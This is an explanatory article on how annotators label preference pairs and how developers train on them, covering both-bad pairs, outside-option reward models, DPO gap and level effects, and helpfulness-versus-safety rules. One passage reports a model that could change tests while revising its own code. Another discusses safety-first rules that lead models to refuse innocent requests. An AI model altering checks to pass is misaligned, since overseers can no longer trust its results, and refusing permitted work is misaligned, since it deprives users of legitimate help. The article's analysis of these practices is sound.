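Picking a winner mainly causes problems later, when the developer can't tell this label from one given to a good response. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, note that researchers often implicitly treat a chosen response as desirable. If a developer collects the chosen responses and trains a chatbot to imitate them, the chatbot will learn to answer 1968.

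### Rejecting both responses

HelpSteer2-Preference, the earlier NVIDIA dataset, required annotators to pick the better response, except that they could select "Neither response is valid" when both were so bad that picking one was pointless.

HelpSteer3-Preference kept the option and defined it more precisely. Both responses must have an overall helpfulness score of 1 or 2 out of 5, and the problems must be egregious. Annotators should choose the option if neither response follows the instructions or gives a correct answer. If both could be improved but do what the prompt asked without a critical error, annotators must state a preference.

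The Moon pair qualifies because neither year is correct. The boundary is less clear when one response scores 1 and the other 2. A score of 2 means the response is slightly usable, and the guidelines allow a preference between responses whose scores differ by 1. Two annotators could therefore agree on both scores but disagree about whether to reject the pair or pick a winner.

A vote to reject both responses can give the developer information that a preference can't, but NVIDIA didn't train its reward models on these votes. Wang and colleagues removed a HelpSteer3 sample if even one annotator chose "Neither response is valid", so a single vote could discard the preferences of up to four other people.

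This rule also makes a pair more likely to be removed when more people label it. Suppose each annotator independently has a 20% chance of rejecting a pair. NVIDIA would remove the pair 49% of the time with three annotators and 67% of the time with five.

HelpSteer2-Preference takes a milder approach, excluding only the votes that rejected both responses. These exclusions, together with skipped tasks, left fewer than 10% of the samples with under three usable labels.

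Removing these samples is a reasonable way to clean a dataset if the developer only wants to train a Bradley-Terry model, because the formula can't represent a rejection of both responses. But the resulting reward model is trained without direct evidence of what people find unacceptable. NVIDIA also trained AI judges on HelpSteer3, and they couldn't reject both responses in a pair either.

### Skipping the item

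A skip means that the annotator isn't the right person to judge the pair, or that the project doesn't want the pair. Skipped pairs give the reward model no training signal.

NVIDIA's annotators flag unsuitable tasks before scoring anything, including tasks that contain personal information, request more than 2,000 words, concern events after July 2024 or require internet access. They also flag requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so they would skip the tablets pair, which is about stopping an antidepressant, even if both responses were dangerous. A reward model trained on the dataset would have to score such answers using what it learned from other subjects.

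A skipped pair may need an expert, while a rejected pair needs a better answer. The form in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* combines skips and rejections in one label, "Both bad / cannot judge", which covers wrong or malformed responses as well as items that annotators can't judge reliably. This probably does little harm in that project, because annotators saw a reference answer and used the form to check an automatic scorer. If a training dataset used this label, the developer wouldn't know whether to send the pair to an expert or ask for a new response.

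Discarding bad responses can also remove the prompts a model could learn the most from. Meta had this problem when preparing coding examples for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Earlier versions of Llama 3 scored each example for correctness and style, and Meta kept only those that passed on both. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

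These were examples for a model to imitate rather than preference pairs. But a labelling project that deletes every pair with two bad responses runs a similar risk, because models are most likely to give two bad responses when the prompt is hard.

### Writing a better response

If the annotator replaces 1968 with 1969, the developer gets a correct answer and two more useful pairs, since 1969 is better than both 1968 and 1959. No other option adds the correct answer to the dataset.

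Meta used a limited form of this for Llama 3's image tasks, where annotators could correct errors in the response they had chosen.

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger editing project at NVIDIA. Annotators first wrote 2 to 10 sentences of feedback on each response. The developers filtered out outliers as they did for preference labels, and different annotators then edited the response using the remaining feedback. The dataset contains 14,461 responses with human edits.

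Yet this project didn't edit responses that most annotators rated "not helpful", because they would have needed a complete rewrite. Editing works best on a response that is mostly sound, such as the Euro 2024 answer with the right team and the wrong city. When a response has nothing worth keeping, someone has to write a new one, which costs more and often requires an expert.

Edits need checking too. Early in the project, many editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought was wrong. In a sample of 3,274 responses that had both a bad edit and a good one, the bad edits shortened the response by an average of 122 characters, while the good ones lengthened it by an average of 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors had an incentive to delete text because deleting is easier than writing. The developers paired each bad edit with the good edit of the same response and used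 the pairs as data.

A language model can sometimes write the correction. When Llama 3's code failed a test, Meta prompted the model to revise it using the error message. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Passing didn't prove the code was right, though, because the model was also allowed to change the tests. Most questions have no automatic test, so someone still has to check the new response.

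Sometimes the better response is the one that admits there isn't enough information. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) applies this to legal questions that a model must answer from supplied text. If the text can't support an answer, a response that declines to answer beats one that tries. Two unsupported answers tie, and the developers discard the pair. Overall, they kept 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

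This rule turns the annotator's rejection into a response that a chatbot can learn to give. It only works if one of the candidates declines to answer, so a developer may have to add such a response. The rule would also be wrong for the Moon pair, because the question has a well-known answer and a chatbot should give it.

### A reward model that learns from rejections

Rho and Lee propose training the reward model on rejections instead of deleting them. They build on discrete choice models, which economists use to study decisions where people can turn down everything on offer. An annotator sees responses A and B and chooses A, B or "neither", which is the outside option.

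The annotator is assumed to judge the value of each option with some random error, then choose the one that seems best. Rejecting both also has a value, which represents the standard a response must meet. Rho and Lee subtract this value from the value of each response to get its reward, so the reward for rejecting both is always 0. With a standard assumption about the random errors, the probabilities are:

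P(A) = exp(rA) / (1 + exp(rA) + exp(rB))

P(B) = exp(rB) / (1 + exp(rA) + exp(rB))

P(neither) = 1 / (1 + exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two responses. Dividing the first line by the third and taking the logarithm gives:

rA = log(P(A) / P(neither))

A's reward is therefore the log-odds of choosing A over rejecting both responses. The reward is positive, and A counts as acceptable, if people choose A more often than they reject both, and negative if they reject both more often.

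The example below applies the formula to invented votes on the Moon pair and the two egg answers from earlier sections:

| Pair | Choose A | Choose B | Choose neither | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon (1968 or 1959) | 15% | 5% | 80% | −1.67 | −2.77 | 1.10 |
| Eggs (long or short) | 72% | 24% | 4% | 2.89 | 1.79 | 1.10 |

In both pairs, three times as many people choose A as B, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would learn a reward gap of 1.10 for each. With the outside option, both egg answers have positive rewards and both Moon answers have negative ones.

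The outside option also changes how votes affect training. Suppose both rewards start at 0. Under Bradley-Terry, a vote for A pushes A's reward up by 0.5 and B's down by 0.5. These pushes are always equal and opposite, so no preference label can directly lower both rewards. With the outside option, a vote for A pushes A's reward up by 0.67 and B's down by 0.33, while a vote for neither pushes both down by 0.33.

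The standard can vary with the prompt. Rho and Lee expect people to demand more of a factual answer than of a creative one, where small errors matter less. The model doesn't estimate this standard separately, because each reward already measures how far a response is above or below it.

Developers have to keep the original share of rejections for this to work. Suppose 80% of votes are for neither, and developers delete some of them until they make up half the data. According to Rho and Lee's formula for the resulting bias, this would raise every reward by 1.39, so a response with a true reward of −1 would appear acceptable. Rho and Lee argue that frequent rejections are a sign that the language model needs improvement, and that developers shouldn't hide this by rebalancing the data.

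The formula can underrate responses that are nearly identical, and the responses in close pairs are often very similar. Suppose half of all annotators would accept an answer shown alone, so its reward should be 0. If they see two versions that differ by one word, about half should still reject both, and the rest might split evenly, with 25% choosing each version. The formula would then give each version a reward of −0.69, although half the annotators find it acceptable. Rho and Lee acknowledge that related options may require a more complex model.

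### When the best of many answers is still bad

Rho and Lee designed their reward model for best-of-N sampling. In this method, a language model writes N responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If all N responses are bad, the user gets the least bad one.

Setting a minimum score doesn't fully solve the problem, because reward models make mistakes, and sampling more responses makes it more likely that a bad one will be accepted. Suppose every response to a hard prompt is bad, and the reward model wrongly gives 5% of them a positive score. With one response, the chance of accepting a bad answer is 5%. With 32 responses and independent errors, the chance that at least one gets a positive score is 81%.

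A larger sample can help with easier prompts because it is more likely to contain a good answer. Rho and Lee's argument applies to prompts for which the language model rarely produces a good answer.

The test used film reviews from IMDB. A small language model with 270 million parameters, trained to write positive reviews, was given the openings of negative reviews to continue in a positive tone. A separate sentiment model scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as acceptable.

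The researchers simulated an annotator instead of having people label the responses. They added random noise to the sentiment scores of two continuations and to a score of 0 for the outside option, then recorded the option with the highest resulting score as the choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these simulated choices.

The reward model accepted 104 bad continuations with one continuation per prompt and 210 with the best of 32, even though average quality had improved.

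To reduce these errors, Rho and Lee generated responses in two batches of 16 and raised the required score as the number of responses grew. They set the required score using prompts for which fewer than 5% of responses were likely to be acceptable. Suppose a single response to such a prompt has a 3% chance of scoring above 0. For a batch of 16, they would require a score that only about 0.2% of these responses exceed, so the chance that any of the 16 passes stays at 3%.

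In the experiment, the required score was 0.599 after the first batch and 0.748 after the second. If no response passed, the system could decline to answer or refer the user to a person. The researchers also tried two batches with the required score fixed at 0, which stops as soon as a batch contains an apparently acceptable response:

| Method | Bad answers accepted | Bad answers rejected | Good answers accepted | Good answers rejected |
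|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, accepted above 0 | 210 | 177 | 1,539 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, accepted above 0 | 225 | 192 | 1,510 | 73 |
| Two batches of 16, rising required score | 63 | 336 | 1,053 | 548 |

The rising score reduced the number of accepted bad answers by 70%, from 210 to 63, but it also rejected 34% of the good answers, compared with 5% for the best of 32. This may be a good trade for a medical chatbot that can refer users to a doctor, but probably not for a chatbot that suggests recipes.

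The reduction in bad answers came from requiring a score well above the acceptability line of 0. With the required score fixed at 0, the system accepted slightly more bad answers than the best of 32, although it ran 22% faster.

The experiment is a limited test of the outside option. The simulated annotators followed the same formula that the reward model assumes, and real people may not. The researchers also didn't compare their reward model with one trained on ordinary preferences, so they didn't measure the benefit of collecting rejections. The size of the test is unclear because the paper reports using 1,000 prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000.

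### Do annotators agree on what is acceptable?

The outside option depends on each annotator's standard, so two people can agree that A is better than B but disagree about whether A is good enough. Rho and Lee let the standard vary between prompts but not between annotators.

Suppose strict annotators choose A 30% of the time, B 10% and neither 60%, while lenient ones choose A 60%, B 20% and neither 20%. Both groups prefer A to B by three to one, so the reward gap is 1.10 for both. But the reward of A is −0.69 for the strict group and 1.10 for the lenient one. If strict annotators label the medical questions and lenient ones label the recipes, the reward model may learn that medical answers are worse, even though only the annotators differed.

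*PairPref* (2026) offers some evidence of how often no reply is acceptable. The benchmark tests when a chatbot should apply a stored preference about a user. Two annotators checked 400 situations, each with several candidate replies, and selected every reply they considered acceptable. Both found no acceptable reply in 20 situations, and only one did in another 26. These counts imply a Cohen's kappa of about 0.57, which is only moderate agreement.

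NVIDIA's rule of removing a sample after one rejection would delete all 46 situations, while requiring both annotators to reject it would delete only 20. So when annotators' standards differ, how a developer combines their votes can matter as much as how the option is worded.

People may also agree less about absolute quality than about which response is better. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), annotators judged how well responses about vaccines were tailored to a reader's concerns and opinions. They agreed on 57.3% of labels when comparing two responses, but on 44.2% when scoring one response at a time. Part of this difference could come from the number of options, since the comparison had three and a scale with more points would produce less agreement by chance. Annotators did not judge whether responses were acceptable in either task.

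Standards can also change over time. On Chatbot Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes rose even for pairs of models that hadn't changed. A reward model trained on old rejections might therefore accept answers that users would now reject.

These problems are a reason to measure how annotators' standards differ, but not to go back to forced choice, which hides the disagreement without resolving it. A project can reduce the differences by giving annotators examples of responses just above and just below the line. It can also have every annotator judge some of the same pairs to see who is unusually strict, then adjust for this in training.

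The annotator could first pick the better response, then mark whether each one is acceptable. The developer could then use the preference even if annotators had different standards for what is acceptable. In the Moon pair, the annotator would prefer 1968, mark both answers as unacceptable and, if the form allows it, enter 1969. Judging each response separately would also avoid the problem with near-identical responses, because a second copy of an answer wouldn't change whether the first is acceptable. The extra questions take time, so a project could ask them only when the annotator gives both responses a low score.

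## Are close pairs and both-bad pairs worth training on?

After annotators have labelled the egg pair and the Moon pair, a developer using DPO has to decide whether to train on them. Studies of this question often mix two quantities. The gap is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, and the level is how good both responses are. Suppose an expert scores responses from 1 to 10:

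| Scores | Gap | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 1 | Both good | The long and short egg answers |
| 9 and 3 | 6 | One good, one bad | "1969" and "1968" for the Moon landing |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | Both bad | "1968" and "1959" |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | Both bad | "1968" and "Nobody has landed on the Moon" |

The label is the same in every row, so the DPO loss contains neither quantity.

Gap and level are hard to separate in real data. On this scale, a chosen response that scores 3 can be at most 2 points better than the rejected one, while one that scores 9 can be up to 8 points better. A developer who keeps only pairs with wide gaps therefore also keeps chosen responses with higher scores, and may credit the gap for an improvement that came from the level.

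### How DPO can make both responses less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other, so it can fall even if both responses become less likely. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model gives each of the two good egg answers a probability of 10%, and training lowers the long answer to 8% and the short one to 4%. The long answer is now twice as likely as the short one, so with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.66. The 8 percentage points they lost have gone to responses outside the pair, which may be better or worse.

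Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) links it to close pairs and suggests that small differences between similar responses make training unstable.

The form of the loss is one reason this can happen. A language model calculates the probability of a response by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Suppose both answers begin "Boil the egg for about", and then one continues with "eleven minutes" and the other with "twelve minutes". The shared opening has the same probability in both, so it cancels out of the loss. The loss therefore doesn't keep those words likely, and an update that widens the gap between the probabilities of "eleven" and "twelve" can also make the opening less likely.

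When training makes both responses in a pair less likely, the harm depends on how good the responses are. If "1968" and "1959" both become less likely, the model improves as long as the lost probability goes to "1969". With the egg pair, the model becomes less likely to give either of two good answers.

### Should developers drop close pairs or imitate them?

Pang and colleagues divided pairs from UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' AI scores, then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The models did worse as the gap in their training pairs narrowed.

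Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue for dropping difficult pairs. They split a dataset in half, train a model on one half with DPO, and measure its loss on each pair in the other half. A high loss means the model predicts the label badly. They do this for three random splits, rank all the pairs by average loss, and train a new model on only the easiest ones. For UltraFeedback, they keep half the pairs. This method, Selective DPO, improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16% over ordinary DPO.

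A pair can be difficult in this sense without being close. If most labels in a dataset favour long answers, a pair in which a short answer is clearly better will also have a high loss. However, Pang and colleagues found that pairs with narrow score gaps tended to have higher losses.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the difficult pairs were simply mislabelled. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, so most of these labels were probably not the wrong way round. They could still have been random, because reversing random labels leaves them random. Results from models of different sizes are better evidence that some difficult pairs contain useful information. A model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on the easiest 64% of a smaller dataset, and one with 14 billion did best on the easiest 81%. If the hardest pairs were pure noise, a larger model should benefit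 from them no more than a small one.

Pang and colleagues propose keeping the close pairs but changing the loss used on them. Their method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the other pairs, starting with the widest gaps. It then trains the model to imitate the chosen response in the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5 points, about 12% of the dataset. Imitation ignores the rejected response, so training makes the long egg answer more likely without directly making the short one less likely.

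The table shows their results. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts, and a tie on it counts as half a win in the table. MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 5.94 |
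| Llama 3 8B | Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 5.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 26.3% | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 15.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B | Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 16.6% | 4.98 |
| Mistral 7B | MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 20.5% | 5.55 |

MixDPO beat DPO in every comparison except Arena-Hard with Llama 3 8B, where it scored almost five points lower. Filtering did worse than Gao and colleagues reported. With Llama 3 8B, filtering nearly doubled the unadjusted win rate but slightly lowered the length-controlled one, which suggests that much of the gain came from longer answers.

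Imitation helped only with the closest pairs. When Pang and colleagues extended it to all pairs with a gap below 1 point, the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B fell from 14.4% to 6.5%. With a limit of 1.5 points, which covers about half the dataset, the win rate fell to 3.8%, almost the same as before preference training. When they applied DPO to the closest tenth of the pairs and imitation to the next-closest tenth, the win rate was 8.7%, so the benefit of MixDPO doesn't come just from adding a round of imitation.

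MixDPO has a weakness with both-bad pairs because it chooses the loss by the gap alone. The Moon pair has a narrow gap, so the model would learn to answer "1968". A developer could avoid this by training the model to imitate a chosen response only if that response is good enough.

### Does the chosen response have to be good?

Three studies compared pairs at different levels and got conflicting results.

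He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, found that the quality of the chosen response had a large effect. They collected responses from 17 open models and had Llama 3.1 70B score them from 0 to 9. They then grouped pairs by the score of the chosen response, kept the mix of score gaps between chosen and rejected responses the same in each group, and used DPO to train a version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or 9 gave results 9.35 points higher, on average across several benchmarks, than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. On Arena-Hard the difference was 17.1 points.

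The low group didn't contain only both-bad pairs, since a response that scores 6 out of 9 may be usable. The effect was also much smaller when He and colleagues added a preference for high-scoring pairs to a training recipe that already used better annotation and moderate gaps, with the average rising from 42.60 to 43.96.

He and colleagues' results on the gap conflict with those of Pang and colleagues. Training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points worked best, with results averaging 1.29 points higher than for 1-point gaps and 5.42 points higher than for gaps of 4 or more. He and colleagues suggest that narrow gaps are noisy and that very wide ones make the task too easy.

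Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied gap and level together. They used a reward model to score responses to UltraFeedback prompts and built four training sets for the same version of Tülu 3 8B. The reward model's scores can be negative, and higher is better:

| Level | Gap | Average score of chosen response | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
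| High | Large | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| High | Small | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Low | Large | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Low | Small | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Raising the level added 7.1 to 8.7 points, compared with 3.0 to 4.6 for widening the gap. But the sets with large gaps also had slightly better chosen responses, so part of the gain from widening the gap came from the level. To isolate the gap, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses of each high-level set and replaced only the rejected ones. A wider gap then added 0.8 to 1.4 points. They didn't repeat this test with the low-level sets, so their results don't show how much the gap matters when both responses are bad.

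Even training on the worst of the four sets raised the model's score above the 12.7% it had before preference training, but it lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions from 74.3 to 72.3.

Pang and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the responses in a pair both scored high or both scored low. They trained models with DPO on 2,000 pairs in which both responses had the same high score, and separately on 2,000 in which both had the same low score. The length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B was 2.7% with the high-scoring pairs and 2.9% with the low-scoring ones. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 4.2% and 3.3%. But responses with equal scores have no known winner, so DPO had little to learn from either set. The test is therefore weak evidence about pairs in which one response is better.

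### Can a model learn from two weak responses?

Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model trained with DPO to write much better responses than the chosen ones in its data. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that it can. They hypothesize that the difference between two weak responses can improve a model even if it already writes better responses than either one.

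In their simplest experiment, a better response is one with more bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B started with an average of 5.9 headings per answer, more than any of the training responses in this table:

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

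Imitation moved the model towards three headings, while DPO kept increasing the number until almost every word was a heading.

A formula that Pan and colleagues derive helps explain this result. If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss gives a response y this probability:

π(y) ∝ πref(y) × (πchosen(y) / πrejected(y))^(1/β)

Here πchosen and πrejected are the frequencies of the response among the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose 60% of chosen responses show their working, compared with 40% of rejected ones and 50% of the reference model's. If β is 1, the trained model will show its working 69% of the time. If β is 0.1, a common setting, it will do so over 99.9% of the time. Under the formula, a model can therefore show a trait far more often than its chosen responses do, although training usually stops before this extreme.

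To test the idea on a realistic scale, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3 8B. The original pairs used responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters, scored by GPT-4o at a cost of about $10,000. The new dataset had about 265,000 pairs, each with responses from a small model and an even smaller one. Nobody labelled them. The researchers assumed that the larger model's response was better, and GPT-4o agreed with this in 80.5% of pairs from their best dataset. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks:

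| Training pairs | Model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu 3 8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Various larger models | 63.0 |

The best of these datasets matched the original without help from a stronger model. It also raised the average of another open model, OLMo 2 7B, from 50.0 to 55.0, about as much as that model's own preference data did.

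Qwen 2.5 3B had almost the same average as Tülu and was much better at advanced maths, so some of Tülu's improvement may have come directly from learning from better answers. The smaller Qwen model provides a cleaner test because it solved only 66.2% of a set of school maths problems, yet training on its answers raised Tülu's score from 76.0% to 79.8%.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for a much simpler model, a linear classifier (the student) that learns from two teachers. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Because the better teacher is closer to the truth, this also moves the student partly towards the truth, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' mistakes move the student in other directions too, but in a model with many dimensions they rarely reinforce the student's own mistakes. For a student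 that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would improve the student if the model has more than 2,000 dimensions.

Training a model to prefer the better of two weak responses can also make it worse in some respects. After training on the best dataset, Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The original preference data also lowered it, but only to 79.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that the larger Qwen model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller one, so training Tülu to prefer the larger model's responses taught it this weakness as well as the larger model's strengths.

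Weak responses aren't necessarily bad. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in the best dataset 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the original. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao and colleagues, 2024), which Geng and colleagues discuss, is a closer match to the Moon pair. Yao and colleagues trained models on pairs in which both answers were verifiably wrong and the chosen one was closer to the truth, and found gains on knowledge puzzles and written biographies.

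### Can these results be reconciled?

The studies by He, Pan and Geng all started with the same version of Tülu 3 8B, so the model's strength can't explain why their results differ, but the quality of the chosen responses relative to the model might. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on 21 combinations of Qwen models. Improving the chosen responses helped until they reached Tülu's own level, and made little difference after that. If the low-scoring responses in the other two studies were well below Tülu's level, all three results could be right. But neither study scored Tülu's own answers to the same prompts.

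To get weak responses, He and Pan selected individual responses that scored badly, while Geng and colleagues took every response from a weak model. A weak model still answers many questions well, so the low-scoring group used by He is probably more like a collection of both-bad pairs than Geng's data.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. When Pan and colleagues raised the level of the sets with large gaps, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by 8.7 points but the school maths score rose by only 0.7. Most of the 11 benchmarks that Geng and colleagues averaged test knowledge, maths, reasoning or code, where the level may matter less than in a chat benchmark.

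The studies disagree mainly about pairs with very wide gaps, which aren't hard to label. Their results for close pairs are more consistent. In the experiment with Qwen models, performance improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 on a scale from 1 to 5, then levelled off. Pang and colleagues also got their worst results from the narrowest gaps, and in He's study, narrow gaps did slightly worse than moderate ones.

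Training on two of the Qwen datasets made Tülu worse. In both datasets, the chosen responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. These were close pairs of strong responses, like the egg pair, and training made both responses less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop in likelihood is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the model would write itself, because training then discourages good behaviour.

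The type of loss explains another apparent conflict. Geng and colleagues found that imitating weak responses lowered performance, but Pang and colleagues found imitation useful for close pairs. Imitation trains the model to match the quality of the chosen response, while DPO trains it on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. A good egg answer is therefore worth imitating even if it is only slightly better than the rejected one. The answer "1968" isn't worth imitating, but it may be useful in a DPO pair with a clearly worse answer. A close both-bad pair is of little use to either method, so the annotator's time is better spent writing a correct answer.

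This conclusion is tentative because no study tested every combination of gap, level and loss, and nearly all the experiments used DPO. Geng and colleagues reran the experiment behind their best result with a related method, SimPO, and got an average of 62.4 instead of 63.4. None of the five studies tested how these pairs affect a separate reward model used for reinforcement learning.

### Do the results apply to human labels?

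None of these experiments selected pairs because people had found them hard to judge. The scores and labels came from AI judges, reward models, or assumptions about model size. People might still see a difference between two responses with close AI scores.

Human labels on close pairs may also be less reliable than those Geng and colleagues used. Their method tolerates mistakes because the larger model's responses are better on average. A person choosing between two nearly equal responses may be close to guessing, as the weakest grade in Meta's data suggests. Habits that annotators share, such as preferring longer answers, also don't average out.

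The studies therefore don't show whether "slightly better" labels from people improve a model, or whether a human choice between two unacceptable responses is more useful than no label. They also can't show whether pairs that divide annotators are harmful in the same way as pairs with similar AI scores. To find out, a developer would have to train models on equal-sized sets of human-labelled pairs, where the sets differ in preference strength but the chosen responses are of similar quality. Both-bad pairs would need a separate comparison, using data that keeps the pairs annotators rejected. NVIDIA's preference data is unsuitable for that test because NVIDIA removes samples marked invalid.

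## Which criterion should win when they conflict?

In the tablets pair, one response is more complete and the other is safer, so the annotator has to decide which quality matters more. Developers have written several kinds of rules for this trade-off, and different rules can lead to opposite labels for the same pair.

### Four kinds of rule

Suppose a user asks how to get mould off a bathroom ceiling. One detailed answer explains step by step how to use diluted bleach, but mentions opening a window only in passing. A more cautious answer suggests soapy water, and a professional cleaner if the mould returns. On scales from 1 to 10, an annotator gives the detailed answer 9 for helpfulness and 6 for safety, and the cautious answer 4 for helpfulness and 8 for safety.

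Under strict priority, one criterion decides the label and the other matters only in a tie. If safety comes first, the cautious answer wins even if its helpfulness score is 1. A safety-first rule favours refusals, because a refusal is rarely the less safe response.

With a minimum standard, the annotator rejects any response below a fixed level of safety, then picks the more helpful remaining response. Differences in safety above the minimum don't count. The annotator needs another instruction for pairs in which both responses fall below the minimum.

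A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The detailed answer is 5 points more helpful and 2 points less safe, so the cautious answer wins only if the weight on safety is more than 2.5 times the weight on helpfulness. Enough helpfulness can make up for very poor safety. With equal weights, a response that scores 10 for helpfulness and 1 for safety beats one that scores 2 and 8.

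Under priority with exceptions, safety normally decides, but the more helpful response wins if it meets certain conditions, such as being much more helpful and only slightly less safe.

| Rule | Setting | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Safety first | Cautious |
| Minimum standard | Safety of at least 5 | Detailed |
| Minimum standard | Safety of at least 7 | Cautious |
| Weighted sum | Equal weights | Detailed (15 to 12) |
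| Weighted sum | Safety counts three times | Cautious (28 to 27) |
| Priority with exceptions | A safety difference of 1 is slight, 2 is not | Cautious |
| Priority with exceptions | A safety difference of 2 is slight | Detailed |

Annotators therefore need to know the settings as well as the kind of rule, either as numbers or through examples.

OpenAI used a minimum standard in one test of InstructGPT, but it applied the minimum to quality and used safety to rank the responses that met it. Annotators ranked continuations of sentences, some of which were rude or violent. If all the continuations were plausible, the less toxic ones ranked higher, even if they were a bit less plausible. The published instructions leave the minimum unclear. They define plausibility on a scale from 1 (not at all plausible) to 7 (excellent), but give a score of 2 as an example of a plausible continuation. The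 2 may be left over from an earlier scale.

The minimum mattered because a model can avoid toxicity by writing almost nothing. The least toxic model in this test, which OpenAI had trained only on sample answers, also wrote the least plausible continuations, and annotators liked its output least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that its continuations may have been very short or degenerate. A rule that always put low toxicity first would have favoured this model.

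### InstructGPT's rule for evaluation

For the main evaluation of InstructGPT, OpenAI wrote a priority rule with exceptions. It defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps with the task. A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless output doesn't hurt people, property, the environment or important institutions.

In most cases, the more truthful and harmless output ranks above the more helpful one. The more helpful output ranks higher only if it meets three conditions:

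- It is much more helpful than the other output. A slightly clearer explanation can't make up for a false statement.
- It is only slightly less truthful or harmless. No amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious error.
- The task doesn't seem to belong to a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

The tablets pair fails the last condition because it concerns medical advice, so the response that sends the user to a doctor wins, no matter how useful the week-by-week schedule might be.

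The mould pair is less clear. The detailed answer is much more helpful, and cleaning isn't on OpenAI's list of high-stakes domains. But the annotator still has to decide whether a passing mention of ventilation makes an answer about bleach slightly or seriously less safe. OpenAI put no numbers on "much" and "slightly" and told annotators to use their best judgement, so two careful people could label this pair differently.

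For borderline cases, OpenAI told annotators to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. This gives every annotator the same situation to imagine. Earlier in the project, annotators judged whether each output was "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

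The customer-assistant question works best when the user bears the risk, as with the bleach, and less well when someone else does. A person who asks for a fake job reference would prefer a convincing one, but it would harm the employer.

### Why the training labels put helpfulness first

The annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data followed the opposite priority, ranking helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Yet Ouyang and colleagues write that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about.

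OpenAI gave several reasons for the difference. Putting harmlessness first requires teaching a model to refuse some requests, and it may then refuse innocent ones too. Different applications carry different risks, so a developer would probably want to adjust refusals after training. Whether a text is harmful also depends on its use, since toxic sentences are a problem in a chatbot but useful for training a toxicity filter. OpenAI left these decisions to later work.

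As a result, the same pair could get opposite labels in training and evaluation without anyone making a mistake. In the tablets pair, an annotator who considered the full schedule more helpful would prefer it in training and reject it in evaluation. If a developer merged the two sets of labels, the annotators would appear to disagree. Anyone who reuses preference data needs to know which trade-off rule the annotators followed.

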